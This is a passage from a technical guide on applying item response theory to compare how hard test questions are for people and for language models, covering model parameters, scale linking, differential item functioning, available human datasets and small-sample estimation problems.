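# Comparing human and model task difficulty with item response theory

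## What item response theory measures

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that jointly estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of right and wrong answers. Psychometricians developed most of it between the 1950s and the 1970s, and testing organisations rely on it to build and score examinations such as the GRE and the SAT. Over the past decade, researchers have also fitted IRT models to the answers of language models. They can compare people with language models by giving both groups the same questions, estimating each question's difficulty separately for each group, and checking whether the same questions are hard for both.

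### Why a total score is not enough

A person and a language model can each answer 70 of 100 test questions correctly and have no mistakes in common. This would happen if the person's mistakes were all on long calculations and the model's were all on questions about where objects end up in a room. Predicting the model's results from the person's would then be wrong for 60 of the 100 questions.

In testing, each question is called an *item*, and the person or model that answers it is a *respondent*. A *response matrix* has one row per respondent and one column per item, with a 1 in each cell for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. The average of a row is the respondent's score, and the average of a column is the item's *proportion correct*, the simplest measure of how hard it is. Proportion correct depends on the group answering as well as on the item. For example, the same equation may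 have a proportion correct of 0.40 in a class of twelve-year-olds and 0.95 among engineers.

He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Alignment*, showed that two populations can have identical score distributions even when the questions that are hard for one are not hard for the other. They took the answers of schoolchildren, mostly aged 11 and 12, to multiple-choice mathematics questions from the online platform Eedi, and randomly shuffled each child's right and wrong answers among the questions. Every child's score stayed the same, but the difficulties estimated from the real and shuffled answers had a correlation of only 0.07, which did not differ significantly from zero. This is an extreme case, since a random shuffle removes any real difference in difficulty between questions.

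### Ability and difficulty on one axis

The simplest IRT model is the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), which most people call the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It gives each respondent one number, the ability θ, and each item one number, the difficulty *b*. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

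A respondent with ability 1 has a 0.73 chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly, since the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37). On an item of difficulty 2, the gap is −1 and the chance falls to 0.27. On an item of difficulty 1, the gap is zero and the chance is one half. The Rasch model therefore defines an item's difficulty as the ability at which a respondent has an even chance of getting it right. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, remarks that the theory equates a person's ability with the difficulty of a problem, and draws both on the same horizontal axis.

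The unit on that axis is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Rearranging the Rasch formula gives log-odds of θ − *b* for a correct answer, so each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Ability minus difficulty, in logits | Chance of a correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.98 |

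One logit changes the chance of a correct answer by 23 percentage points in the middle of the scale but by only three near the top. Differences between percentages therefore shrink as a group approaches a perfect score. This matters for language models because many of them get nearly everything right on older tests.

Software estimates θ and *b*, which cannot be observed directly, by finding the values that make the observed response matrix most probable. Psychometricians call estimating the item parameters *calibration*. Under the Rasch model, a respondent who answers every item correctly has an ability estimate of plus infinity, because a higher ability always fits a perfect record better. For the same reason, an item that everyone answers correctly has no finite difficulty estimate. An item that nearly all respondents get right (a *saturated item*) provides little information about how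 they differ. The information an item provides about a respondent is P(1 − P), which peaks at 0.25 when ability equals difficulty and drops to about 0.05 when the chance of success is 0.95.

The Rasch model also gives the same ability estimate to every pattern of answers with the same total score. A test of five items, for example, has 32 possible patterns of right and wrong answers but only six possible scores. If an analyst put the person and the language model with 70 correct answers into one Rasch calibration, both would get the same θ. Fitting IRT does not by itself reveal that they made different mistakes. The analyst can find these differences by estimating item difficulties separately for people and for models, or by checking how improbable a respondent's pattern is.

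### Discrimination and guessing

The Rasch model treats all items as equally good at separating strong respondents from weak ones. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) drops that restriction and gives each item a *discrimination*, *a*, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

With a discrimination of *a* = 2, the respondent of ability 1 has a 0.88 chance of answering the item of difficulty 0 correctly, compared with 0.73 under the Rasch model. With *a* = 0.5, the chance is 0.62. Low discrimination often means that something other than the intended ability, such as ambiguous wording, determines the answer.

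When items differ in discrimination, their ranking from easiest to hardest can depend on the respondent's ability. Rasch curves are parallel, so if one item is harder than another, it is harder for everybody, but curves with different slopes cross. Suppose item A has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, and item B has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 0.5. A is easier by its *b* value, and a respondent of ability 1 has an 88% chance of answering it correctly, compared with 56% for B. But a respondent of ability −2 has a 2% chance on A and a 22% chance on B. A comparison between a strong group and a weak one can therefore show a reversal that has nothing to do with one group being human.

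Multiple-choice tests raise a further difficulty, because a respondent who knows nothing will still pick the right option some of the time. The three-parameter logistic model (3PL) adds a floor, *c*:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (1 - c)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

With four options, a natural value for the floor *c* is 0.25. A respondent of ability 1 facing an item of difficulty 2 and discrimination 1 then has a 0.45 chance of answering correctly, instead of 0.27. The difficulty *b* now marks the ability at which that chance is halfway between the floor and 1, here 0.625. In practice *c* can differ from one divided by the number of options. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, note that it can fall below that value when one wrong option systematically attracts respondents. They use a four-parameter version that adds a ceiling, *d*, for items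 on which even very strong respondents fail to match the answer key, sometimes because the key is wrong.

Models with more parameters fit the answers more closely, but the extra parameters may be less stable. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL models to the answers of 102 language models on grade-school mathematics problems in eleven languages, one language at a time. They measured how well the eleven rankings of the items agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. In the 2PL fits, the agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Since the discrimination rankings agreed so little across languages even with the same respondents, a difference in discrimination between people and models is weak evidence of anything. Difficulty is the safer parameter to compare, though its agreement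 was not high either.

### A scale with no natural zero

A difficulty of 1.3 can be interpreted only relative to a chosen zero point. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and therefore every predicted probability, unchanged. In the 2PL and 3PL models, the unit is arbitrary as well. Van der Linden and Barrett (2015), in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, give the general rule that replacing θ by *u*θ + *v*, *b* by *ub* + *v* and *a* by *a*/*u* leaves the 3PL model's predictions unchanged for any positive number *u* and any number *v*. Because all these versions fit the data equally well, the analyst has to choose one, usually by setting the mean ability of the respondents in the calibration to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

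Calibrating two groups separately causes a problem, because "the average respondent" is different in each group. Suppose three items work identically for people and language models. On a common scale, the people have mean ability 0 and standard deviation 1, while the models have mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Each calibration sets its own group to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with the following result.

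| Item | Difficulty, calibrated on people | Difficulty, calibrated on models | Models minus people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Second | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Third | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The differences in the last column come entirely from the two conventions, so they don't show that models find all three items easier than people do, or that the models' advantage is largest on the third. The subtraction makes sense only after *linking*, which means finding the *u* and *v* that convert one scale to the other. Analysts usually estimate these from *anchor items*, which they assume work the same way in both groups.

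Two sets of difficulties can be correlated without linking them first. The Pearson correlation subtracts each list's own mean and divides by its own standard deviation, which removes any *v* and any positive *u*. In the table, the correlation between the two columns of difficulties is exactly 1, as it should be for items that work identically. Rank correlations are also unaffected, because stretching or shifting a list doesn't change its order. When He-Yueya and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 respondents answering 50 items that worked identically for both, sampling error kept the correlation between the difficulties below 1. It was 0.954 when the groups had equal abilities and 0.945 when one group was a full unit weaker and half as spread out.

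A correlation is one number for the whole test, so it can show that the two orderings disagree but not which items are responsible. To find those items, an analyst has to examine the differences between individual difficulties, which requires linking.

### What the models assume

One assumption behind all of these formulas is *unidimensionality*, which means that one main ability accounts for who gets what right. A mathematics test written in long English sentences may violate it, because the results depend on both reading and mathematical skill, and some respondents are much better at one than the other. The assumption is a matter of degree, since *Item Response Theory* (Columbia Public Health) requires one dominant trait, which leaves room for minor ones. Analysts have reason to check it for language models, because *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026)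 found that several dimensions predicted 81 models' responses to a safety benchmark better than one did.

*Local independence* means that, among respondents of the same ability, getting one item right is unrelated to getting another right. Across a whole class, answers to two algebra items will correlate, often strongly, because good pupils tend to get both right and weak pupils tend to get both wrong. Partchev points out that this correlation should vanish among pupils of equal ability. It will not vanish if both items depend on the same diagram, because a pupil who misreads the diagram gets both wrong. The fitted IRT model then counts one misreading as two separate pieces of evidence. A related assumption is that respondents answer independently of one another, which is mostly true of pupils in an examination hall but may not be true of two language models from the same developer.

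*Parameter invariance* is the assumption that items keep the same parameters in different groups, apart from the choice of scale. It lets a test publisher estimate difficulties on one sample and then score people who were not in it. The assumption can fail for ordinary reasons. *Child development with the D-score* gives the example of climbing stairs as a test of motor development. Children in some cultures rarely encounter stairs, so two equally able children may have different chances of success. Comparing people with language models tests whether invariance holds between them. If it held completely, difficulties calibrated on people would also apply to models.

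### Differential item functioning

When invariance fails for an item, psychometricians say the item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF), meaning that respondents of equal ability from two groups differ in their chance of answering it correctly. The definition requires equal ability because otherwise every item would show DIF whenever one group was stronger than the other.

DIF is *uniform* when the disadvantage, in logits, is the same at every ability. The item then has the same discrimination in both groups but a different difficulty. Suppose an item has discrimination 1 in both groups and, after linking, difficulty 0 for people and 1 for language models. At ability 1, a person has a 73% chance of success and a model 50%; at ability −1, the chances are 27% and 12%. People have the advantage at every ability, but the gap in probability is small at very high abilities because both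 groups nearly always succeed. DIF is *non-uniform* when the discrimination differs between groups. If the item instead has difficulty 0 in both groups, but discrimination 1 for people and 2 for models, the model has the advantage at ability 1, 88% to 73%, and the person has it at ability −1, 27% to 12%. These differences can cancel when averaged over all abilities, making the item look fair. The Rasch model has no discrimination parameter that can differ between groups, so an analysis based on it can test only for uniform DIF.

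Groups can differ in average score without any DIF, and DIF can occur even when their averages are the same. Psychometricians call a real difference in ability between groups *impact*, as in *Score‐based tests for parameter instability in ordinal factor models*, and distinguish it from DIF. *Checking Equity* (Martinková and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two datasets. In the first, 669 undergraduates took a 20-item test on homeostasis, the body's regulation of its internal state. Men averaged 12.70 and women 11.92, a statistically significant gap, yet three methods found no item with DIF. In the second, which was simulated, 1,000 men and 1,000 women had exactly the same distribution of scores, with a mean of 11.60, but two of the 20 items had DIF by construction, and all three methods detected both. *Checking Equity* concedes that such exact cancellation is improbable in real data.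 Partial cancellation, however, requires no special conditions. A language model may match the human average on a benchmark because many such differences offset one another.

DIF usually means that an item draws on a second ability in which the groups differ. Whether that ability belongs in the test is a separate judgement, so DIF does not show that the item is defective. On a Czech admission test for medical school, women did better than men with the same overall score on an item about childhood illnesses. Content experts attributed this to women spending more time with children. The faculty kept the item because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses.

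Because the IRT scale has no natural zero, DIF can only be measured relative to other items that the analyst assumes are fair. Suppose every item on a test were one logit harder for language models than for people of equal ability. An IRT model in which all items work identically for both groups and the language models have one logit less ability would fit the answers just as well. The response data therefore can't distinguish a disadvantage spread evenly over the whole test from lower ability.

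### From examinations to language models

Lalor, Wu and Yu brought IRT to language processing in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016), which proposed it as an alternative to plain accuracy. They studied textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. They chose 180 sentence pairs from an existing dataset, divided them into two sets of 90, and had about 1,000 crowd workers label each set. Recognising entailment, contradiction and neutral pairs behaved as three separate abilities rather than one, so the researchers built a scale for each. Of the 180 items, 124 passed their checks of fit and discrimination.

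They then placed a neural network of the time, an LSTM, on these human scales. On entailment items whose label all five original annotators had agreed on, the network had an accuracy of 96.5%, which sounds close to mastery, but its estimated ability put it at the 45th percentile of the crowd workers. On the corresponding contradiction items its accuracy was lower, 87.9%, and its ability put it at the 94th percentile. The entailment items were easy for everyone. (The accuracies come from a larger pool of items than the abilities do, so the two columns are not strictly parallel.)

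This design calibrated the items on people alone and scored the network as if it were another person. It assumed that the difficulties estimated from crowd workers also held for an LSTM. This assumption is parameter invariance, applied to groups that differ much more than two groups of students do. With only one network, the study could not estimate difficulties for machines to check the assumption.

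Later studies mostly left out human respondents and calibrated items on language models instead, because collecting a thousand people's answers for every new benchmark is expensive and models' answers are cheaper. The 2024 tutorial by Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, *Item Response Theory for Natural Language Processing*, lists the uses that followed, including building test sets, rethinking leaderboards and selecting training examples. The studies have also grown larger. Land and Bikel started from 20,986 items and calibrated on 114 language models. They were interested in the items, many of which turned out to have wrong answer keys. An ability of 0 in their analysis means the average of those 114 models, whereas in the 2016 study it meant the average crowd worker.

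## Choosing the people, the models and the test conditions

Estimated difficulties depend on who takes the test and under what conditions. Lalor and colleagues' crowd workers, for example, might have produced quite different difficulties if they had been given a grammar book. So before fitting an item response model, the analyst has to decide which people's and which models' answers to use, and what the respondents may see and do while they answer.

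### Where human difficulties come from

The most informative source is a response matrix from a defined population, with each person's answers kept separate. The analyst can then fit any IRT model, estimate the error in each difficulty, and look for DIF, which requires knowing how well each person did overall. Even a full matrix describes only the people in it. He-Yueya and colleagues note that their Eedi data cover only pupils in England who choose to use the platform, and that these pupils may have learned between questions, although IRT assumes no such learning.

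Published item parameters rank below this. The testing organisation releases each item's proportion correct or difficulty *b*, but not the individual answers. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared 18 language models with published data from two testing programmes in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* Without individual answers, they could not calculate how strongly success on each item correlated with success on the whole test. One programme had also rescaled its difficulties without documenting how, so they could not reconstruct its item curves and left that programme out of their IRT analysis. An undocumented rescaling usually preserves the ranking of the items, but the analyst can no longer express the differences in difficulty in logits.

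Published proportions correct can mislead when different people answered different items. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2023), in *CamChoice*, describe reading questions that Cambridge tries out on learners of English at the matching level, from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the highest). Learners answered 59% of the B1 questions correctly and 69% of the C2 questions, which makes C2 look easier, but the C2 learners were also more proficient. A single reading model, whose ability was the same for both sets, scored 90% on B1 and 64% on C2. Learners' proportions correct can be compared within a level, but they can be compared across levels only after linking.

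Expert ratings measure what a teacher or examiner believes about pupils. They don't record the mistakes pupils actually make, and someone who knows the answer may not notice which wrong option is tempting. Experts also disagree. In a competition built on Eedi data, Wang, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Results and Insights from Diagnostic Questions*, had five evaluators judge which question in each of 40 pairs was of higher quality. The researchers considered these judgements so subjective that they scored each algorithm against whichever expert it matched best. Experts may agree more about difficulty than about quality, but an analyst who relies on their difficulty ratings should at least report how well the raters agree.

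Proxies such as school grade, answer length and solution time come last, because they measure something else that tends to accompany difficulty. School grade indicates when a curriculum introduces a topic and gives every item in that grade the same value. Features of the text do little better, at least in medicine. Yaneva, North and colleagues (2024), in *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty*, invited teams to predict the difficulty of medical licensing questions from their wording. The best of 17 teams had a typical error of 0.299, against 0.311 for a baseline that ignores the wording altogether. Predictions of the average time examinees spent on a question improved much more on the baseline, with an error of 23.9 seconds instead of 31.7. Wording therefore tells more about how long a question takes than about how many people get it wrong. A long case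 history takes time to read even when the diagnosis is obvious. (Human working time also serves as a scale for AI progress, which is a different use with its own problems.)

### The human data that researchers can use

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that the key challenge in this kind of comparison is finding item difficulties measured by testing real students, since most earlier work used private data. These are the main usable datasets.

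| Dataset | People | Items | Human data | Described by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eedi mathematics, largest set | 118,971 pupils, aged about 7 to 18 | 27,613 | 15.9 million individual answers | Wang and colleagues |
| Eedi mathematics, text version | 2,287 pupils, mostly 11 to 12 | 573 | 443,433 individual answers | He-Yueya and colleagues |
| US medical licensing (USMLE) | About 300 or more first-time examinees per item, from US and Canadian medical schools | 667 | Rescaled proportion correct, mean response time | Yaneva and colleagues |
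| Cambridge reading | Learners of English, levels B1 to C2 | 120 passages with several questions each | Share choosing each option, for 78 passages | Liusie and colleagues |
| SAT | US college applicants | 1,338 reading and writing, 1,385 mathematics | Easy, medium or hard | Li and colleagues |
| US national assessment (NAEP) | US pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 | 549 in reading, history and economics | Share choosing each option, IRT parameters | Säuberli and colleagues |

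Eedi is the only one of these datasets with individual answers, but its largest set can't be used to test models because it gives only the topic of each question. A separate set of 948 questions, with answers from 4,918 pupils, includes images of the questions. He-Yueya and colleagues transcribed these images and dropped the questions with diagrams, which left 573. Most pupils attempted only some of the questions, so the resulting matrix of pupils and questions is only about a third full.

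The other datasets differ in which questions they include and how they record difficulty. Studies of the Cambridge data count its questions differently. Liusie and colleagues have 658, of which 448 come with option shares, while Li and colleagues have 793, and Säuberli and colleagues found option shares for 504. The Cambridge release also deliberately keeps questions that would have failed Cambridge's own review, so some unusual difficulty values reflect flawed questions. The SAT labels sort more than a thousand mathematics questions into three categories and don't rank the questions within each category. The 549 NAEP items are the four-option questions that Säuberli and colleagues judged answerable from text. The public NAEP tool holds more than 3,000 questions, according to the South Carolina Department of Education's *Tools and Applications*. *Prediction of Item Difficulty for Reading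 Comprehension Items* recovered IRT difficulties from percent-correct figures for New York and Texas reading tests in grades 3 to 8.

Testing organisations keep most of what they know confidential because they can't use a leaked question in a live examination. NAEP releases about a quarter of the items on each assessment, according to the Alaska Department of Education's *Public Access to Questions*. Yaneva and colleagues mention a 2019 study with 12,038 items from the medical licensing examination, about 18 times as many as in the public set. They say the lack of public data has left research fragmented and its results impossible to compare.

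Released data can come with restrictions too. The licence for Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *The Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) forbids passing the questions on, and allows commercial models only if the provider does not retain the data for training. It also requires approval to release statistics derived from the data, apparently including a table of question difficulties for models. These terms protect the questions from ending up in training data but make a published comparison hard to check.

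For models, the obstacle to getting item-level responses is mostly habit. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every benchmark run already produces a response matrix, which evaluators throw away after computing the average. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. One of its examples is a test of basic deduction about which animals fear which. The test's items clustered by correct answer, with "sheep" items in one cluster, nearly all "wolf" items in another, and "mouse" and "cat" items in a third. Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animal they tended to name, which an average score could not have revealed.

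Critics worry that such releases will put more test questions into training data. The paper replies that developers can filter out questions they know about, and that evaluators can hold some items back, restrict access or delay publication. The evaluators' measures are more convincing, because filtering only works if developers do it. Another objection is the extra work. The paper answers that nobody has to rerun a model, but acknowledges that pooling and maintaining the data takes continuing effort. The case for release seems strong for models but is weaker for comparisons with people, since an archive of model responses contains no human answers, and the owners of human answers have commercial and security reasons not to release them.

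### Four kinds of model respondent

Different models are the closest counterpart to different people. They differ in size and training, so differences between their answers reflect real differences in what they can do. Li and colleagues, for example, treated 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, as a class of students and fitted a Rasch model to their answers. However, such a class is not a sample from a defined population. It consists of whatever models the researchers could run, and its average ability changes when they add more. Researchers also need to include weak models, because many items are saturated when all the models are strong.

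Running one model repeatedly costs less than testing many models. Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Twenty runs are useful for estimating that model's chance of success on each item, but not for measuring how models differ.

A third option is to tell a model to play a student. He-Yueya and colleagues gave models the age, gender and free-school-meal status of real pupils. This brought the models' difficulty ordering closer to the pupils', but the two still agreed far less than two groups of pupils do with each other. Adding more details did not help. Li and colleagues asked models to play a student of low, average or high proficiency, and found that accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, so the simulated students had nearly the same ability. For example,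 GPT-4o's accuracy on the medical questions rose from 95.2% to 96.0% when it was told to be a weak student.

Researchers can also weaken models deliberately. In 2019, Lalor and colleagues did this by training many models on part of the data or on data with some wrong labels. Säuberli and colleagues describe these groups of models as artificial crowds. This method produces a spread of ability that the researcher controls. But a model trained on wrong labels may not fail on the same questions as a beginner, and training hundreds of large models this way would be very expensive.

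Säuberli and colleagues used a method that needs less computation and works on already trained models. They adjusted the *temperature*, a setting that moves probability from the most likely answer to the others, until a model's distribution over the four options matched the pupils' as closely as possible. This lowers a model's confidence but never changes which option is most likely, so it introduces no new misconceptions.

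All four kinds of respondent answer the questions, but a researcher can instead show a model a question with its correct answer and ask how hard students would find it. Li and colleagues call a model that answers questions an *actor* and one that rates their difficulty an *observer*. IRT difficulties for models are estimated from actors' answers, while an observer's estimate is closer to an expert rating. A model's ratings as an observer may not match its own errors as an actor. Li and colleagues took pairs of questions, one that a model got wrong and one that it got right, and checked how often the model had rated the one it got wrong as harder. The models averaged 56%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best model, GPT-5, reached 67%.

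Role-play can make it difficult to separate a model's own difficulty with a problem from its prediction of a person's difficulty. In one prompt, He-Yueya and colleagues ask the model to judge whether the described pupil could solve the problem and to answer accordingly. A wrong answer then reflects a prediction about an 11-year-old and gives little evidence of which problems are hard for the model itself.

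### Why repeated runs are not separate test takers

Suppose six models each answer an item 20 times, giving 120 answers. Treating them as 120 respondents would make the item's difficulty look very precise. But if one of the models reliably gets the item wrong, its 20 failures are mostly the same failure 20 times over. The usual correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to prompts written from shared templates, gives an *effective sample size*:

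$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *m* is the number of runs per model, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same model on the item. Knowing which model produced an answer does not help to predict it if ρ is 0, while each model gives the same answer on every run if ρ is 1.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of *n* independent answers, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/*n*. When each answer has correlation ρ with the *m* − 1 others from its own model, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would give the same variance.

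With an illustrative ρ of 0.8, the 120 answers from 20 runs of each of the six models are equivalent to 120/(1 + 19 × 0.8), or about 7 independent respondents. One run per model would have given 6. Increasing the number of runs to 100 per model gives 7.48, and the limit is 6/0.8, or 7.5, however many runs are added. Adding a seventh model therefore helps more than any number of further runs of the first six.

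A value of 0.8 is plausible, although the available measurements come from a slightly different setting. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models classify the same items repeatedly and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings gave as much information as one to two independent ones. That paper grouped one model's runs by item, whereas the example above groups the runs on one item by model. Both correlations approach 1 when models nearly always repeat their answers, as they do at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely word. According to *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values with 225 short scenarios, counting each run as a separate observation would have raised the sample to 6,750 and made standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

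*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), however, cites a competition report in which sampling at high temperature largely removed the correlation between one model's errors. Researchers should therefore estimate ρ from their own runs instead of assuming it. But even if a model's runs are independent, they all share that model's chance of success on the item. Repeated runs can estimate that chance, but they don't show how it varies between models, which a calibration on a population of models has to capture.

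He-Yueya and colleagues compared models with 150 pupils. They ran each of 10 models 15 times, across three temperatures, and fitted the Rasch model to all 150 sets of answers. If runs of the same model were correlated at ρ = 0.8, those sets would be worth only about 12 independent respondents. Some of the models were also related, since the 10 included three versions of one DeepSeek model and two versions each of two Llama 3 models.

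Near-copies of this kind are common on public leaderboards, where anyone can fine-tune a popular model and submit the result. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) excluded all fine-tuned, merged, fused, distilled and continually pretrained models when fitting IRT for their adaptive testing method, because clusters of very similar models could skew the fit. They also kept only the final version of any model that appeared at several stages of training, which left 102 models. The same rule would leave at most six of He-Yueya and colleagues' ten models.

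The rule suited Hofmann and colleagues, who wanted to track models during pretraining. It would not work unchanged for a comparison between people and the chatbots they use, because those chatbots are all fine-tuned. Keeping one model from each line of descent would serve the same purpose, but it would not guarantee independence. *When More Sampling Hurts* reports that nine distinct models acting as judges made errors that correlated at about 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only about two independent votes.

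### Conditions to match or record

Images are the most obvious mismatch. The medical examinees saw x-rays and photographs that the public dataset omits, though it labels the questions that used them. A model may fail such a question only because it lacks the image. He-Yueya and colleagues removed questions with diagrams, while Säuberli and colleagues replaced images with their written descriptions and discarded questions that still could not be answered. Both approaches limit the comparison to questions that can be answered from text.

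Tools can change what an item measures. A long multiplication tests little more than typing if a calculator is available, and a question about a historical date tests searching if web search is available. If the people had no tools, the models should have none either, or the researcher should at least record which ones the models used. OpenEval's format has fields for tools and outside resources, and it stores the original question separately from the text the model received.

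Time limits are harder to match. The medical examinees worked through blocks of 45 to 60 minutes and could return to earlier questions. A model usually gets one question at a time and has a limit on *tokens*, the word fragments it reads and writes. If it reaches the limit before answering, the scorer typically marks the question wrong, so questions that need long working look harder than they are. Eedi shows the opposite mismatch. Wang and colleagues quote guidelines under which a good question on the platform should take pupils less than 10 seconds, yet He-Yueya and colleagues asked some of their models to reason step by step.

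The answer format matters for the same reason. Säuberli and colleagues told models to give only a letter and read off the probability of each of the four letters, so the models couldn't write out any working. Without working, a model may do just as well on a history question but much worse on a multi-step calculation. Models are also sensitive to the order of the options, so Säuberli and colleagues asked each question four times, with every option appearing once in each position, and averaged the results.

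The rule for scoring missing answers can greatly change an item's estimated difficulty. The National Center for Education Statistics, which runs NAEP, describes its rules in *Treatment of Missing Responses in NAEP*. It usually counts unanswered questions at the end of a block as not reached and analyzes them as if the pupil had never seen them. But if the last question asks for a long written answer, a blank usually goes into the lowest scoring category. Suppose 60 of 100 pupils reach the last question and 45 get it right. The proportion correct is 0.75 if the analyst ignores the other 40 pupils and 0.45 if the analyst counts them as wrong, a difference of 1.3 logits.

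Models rarely run out of time in this sense, but they refuse questions, get cut off, or answer in a form that the scoring software cannot read. Pupils' answers can be unreadable too. NCES's *Results from Additional Quality Control Procedures to Capture Missing Student Responses* reports that, in 2025, scoring machines recorded answers as missing when pupils had ticked or circled an oval instead of filling it in. Researchers should log refusals, cut-offs and unreadable answers separately, so they can apply the human test's scoring rule to the models and check whether the difficulty ordering changes under a different rule.

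## Estimating difficulty from a small or clustered set of models

Benchmarks for language models usually have many more items than respondents, unlike most examinations. The text version of the Eedi data has 2,287 pupils for 573 questions, whereas *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calibrated 41,871 items on 12 language models. That gives about half a million answers, but each item's difficulty is estimated from only 12 of them. Adding items helps to estimate the models' abilities, but the estimate of an item's difficulty becomes much more precise only with more models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that asking the same model again does not add a respondent.

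Under the Rasch model with known abilities, the standard error of a difficulty estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. The total information is the sum of P(1 − P) over respondents, where P is each respondent's probability of answering correctly. The standard error falls slowly as respondents are added.

| Independent respondents | Standard error in logits, 50% success | Standard error in logits, 90% success |
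| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

With 12 models, two items of medium difficulty whose true difficulties are one logit apart would be ranked in the wrong order about one time in nine, and easy items would be misordered more often.

### Items that every model passes or fails

An item that all 12 models answer correctly has no finite difficulty estimate. Software that doesn't check for this case reports a large negative number that depends on its stopping rule, not on the item.

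Small samples often produce items that every model passes. If each of 12 independent models has a 95% chance of passing an item, all of them pass it 54% of the time. With 100 such models, all of them pass it less than 1% of the time.

Most researchers delete items that every model gets right or every model gets wrong. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) analysed 172 models on 22 datasets and removed these items, along with questions that fewer than 30 models had answered. Deleting items with identical responses is harmless for ranking models, since those items don't distinguish between them, but it is a bad default for comparing models with people. An item that every model passes and 60% of people fail may be the clearest mismatch in the test, and deletion removes it from the comparison.

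One alternative is to report a bound on the item's difficulty. Suppose 12 models of about the same ability all pass the item. If its difficulty were less than 1.26 logits below their ability, the chance of all 12 passing would be under 5%, so the difficulty is probably at least 1.26 logits below their ability. If 100 such models all passed, the bound would be 3.5 logits.

Another option is a *prior*, a distribution of plausible difficulties that the analyst sets before seeing the answers. It keeps the estimate finite by penalising extreme values. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) puts normal priors on both abilities and item parameters to stabilise a fit with many items and few respondents. But the prior largely determines a saturated item's estimated difficulty, and all saturated items with the same respondents get the same estimate,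 so they should count as tied.

Takayama and Shimizu get more information from each multiple-choice answer by using the probability a model gives to the correct option, which is available for some models. Twelve models may all answer an item correctly but give the correct option probabilities ranging from 0.6 to 0.99. These differences carry information about the item's difficulty that is lost when every correct answer is scored as 1. In their simulations, adding respondents with probabilities improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding respondents with right-or-wrong answers. Adding noisier right-or-wrong answers to an already precise set of probabilities could even increase the error.

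The method assumes that the probability a model assigns to the right option equals its chance of answering correctly when its answers are scored right or wrong. Takayama and Shimizu combined probabilities from one leaderboard with right-or-wrong records from another and found systematic shifts in ability between the two. People don't produce these probabilities, and models that reason before answering often don't produce usable ones.

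### Discriminations that run to extremes

The 2PL model can also estimate an infinite discrimination for an item that separates the respondents perfectly by luck. Suppose four models have abilities −2, −1, 1 and 2, and an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. There is a 41% chance that the two weaker models fail and the two stronger ones pass. The same pattern would have a probability of 75% if the discrimination were 2 and 99% if it were 5, and the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, with infinite discrimination. Perfect separation is rarer with more models, but it has many chances to occur in a benchmark with thousands of items.

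*Estimability before accuracy* (Özdemir, 2026) measured how quickly this improves with sample size. The study simulated classes of 40 to 200 students answering 20 items, with true discriminations between 1 and 2, and fitted the 2PL model to each class. With 40 students and no missing answers, only 42% to 46% of the fits produced a usable solution. The successful fits had the following errors.

| Students | Largest discrimination, on average | Typical error in discrimination | Typical error in difficulty |
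| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 5.77 | 1.29 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 4.00 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 120 | 3.05 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 2.64 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

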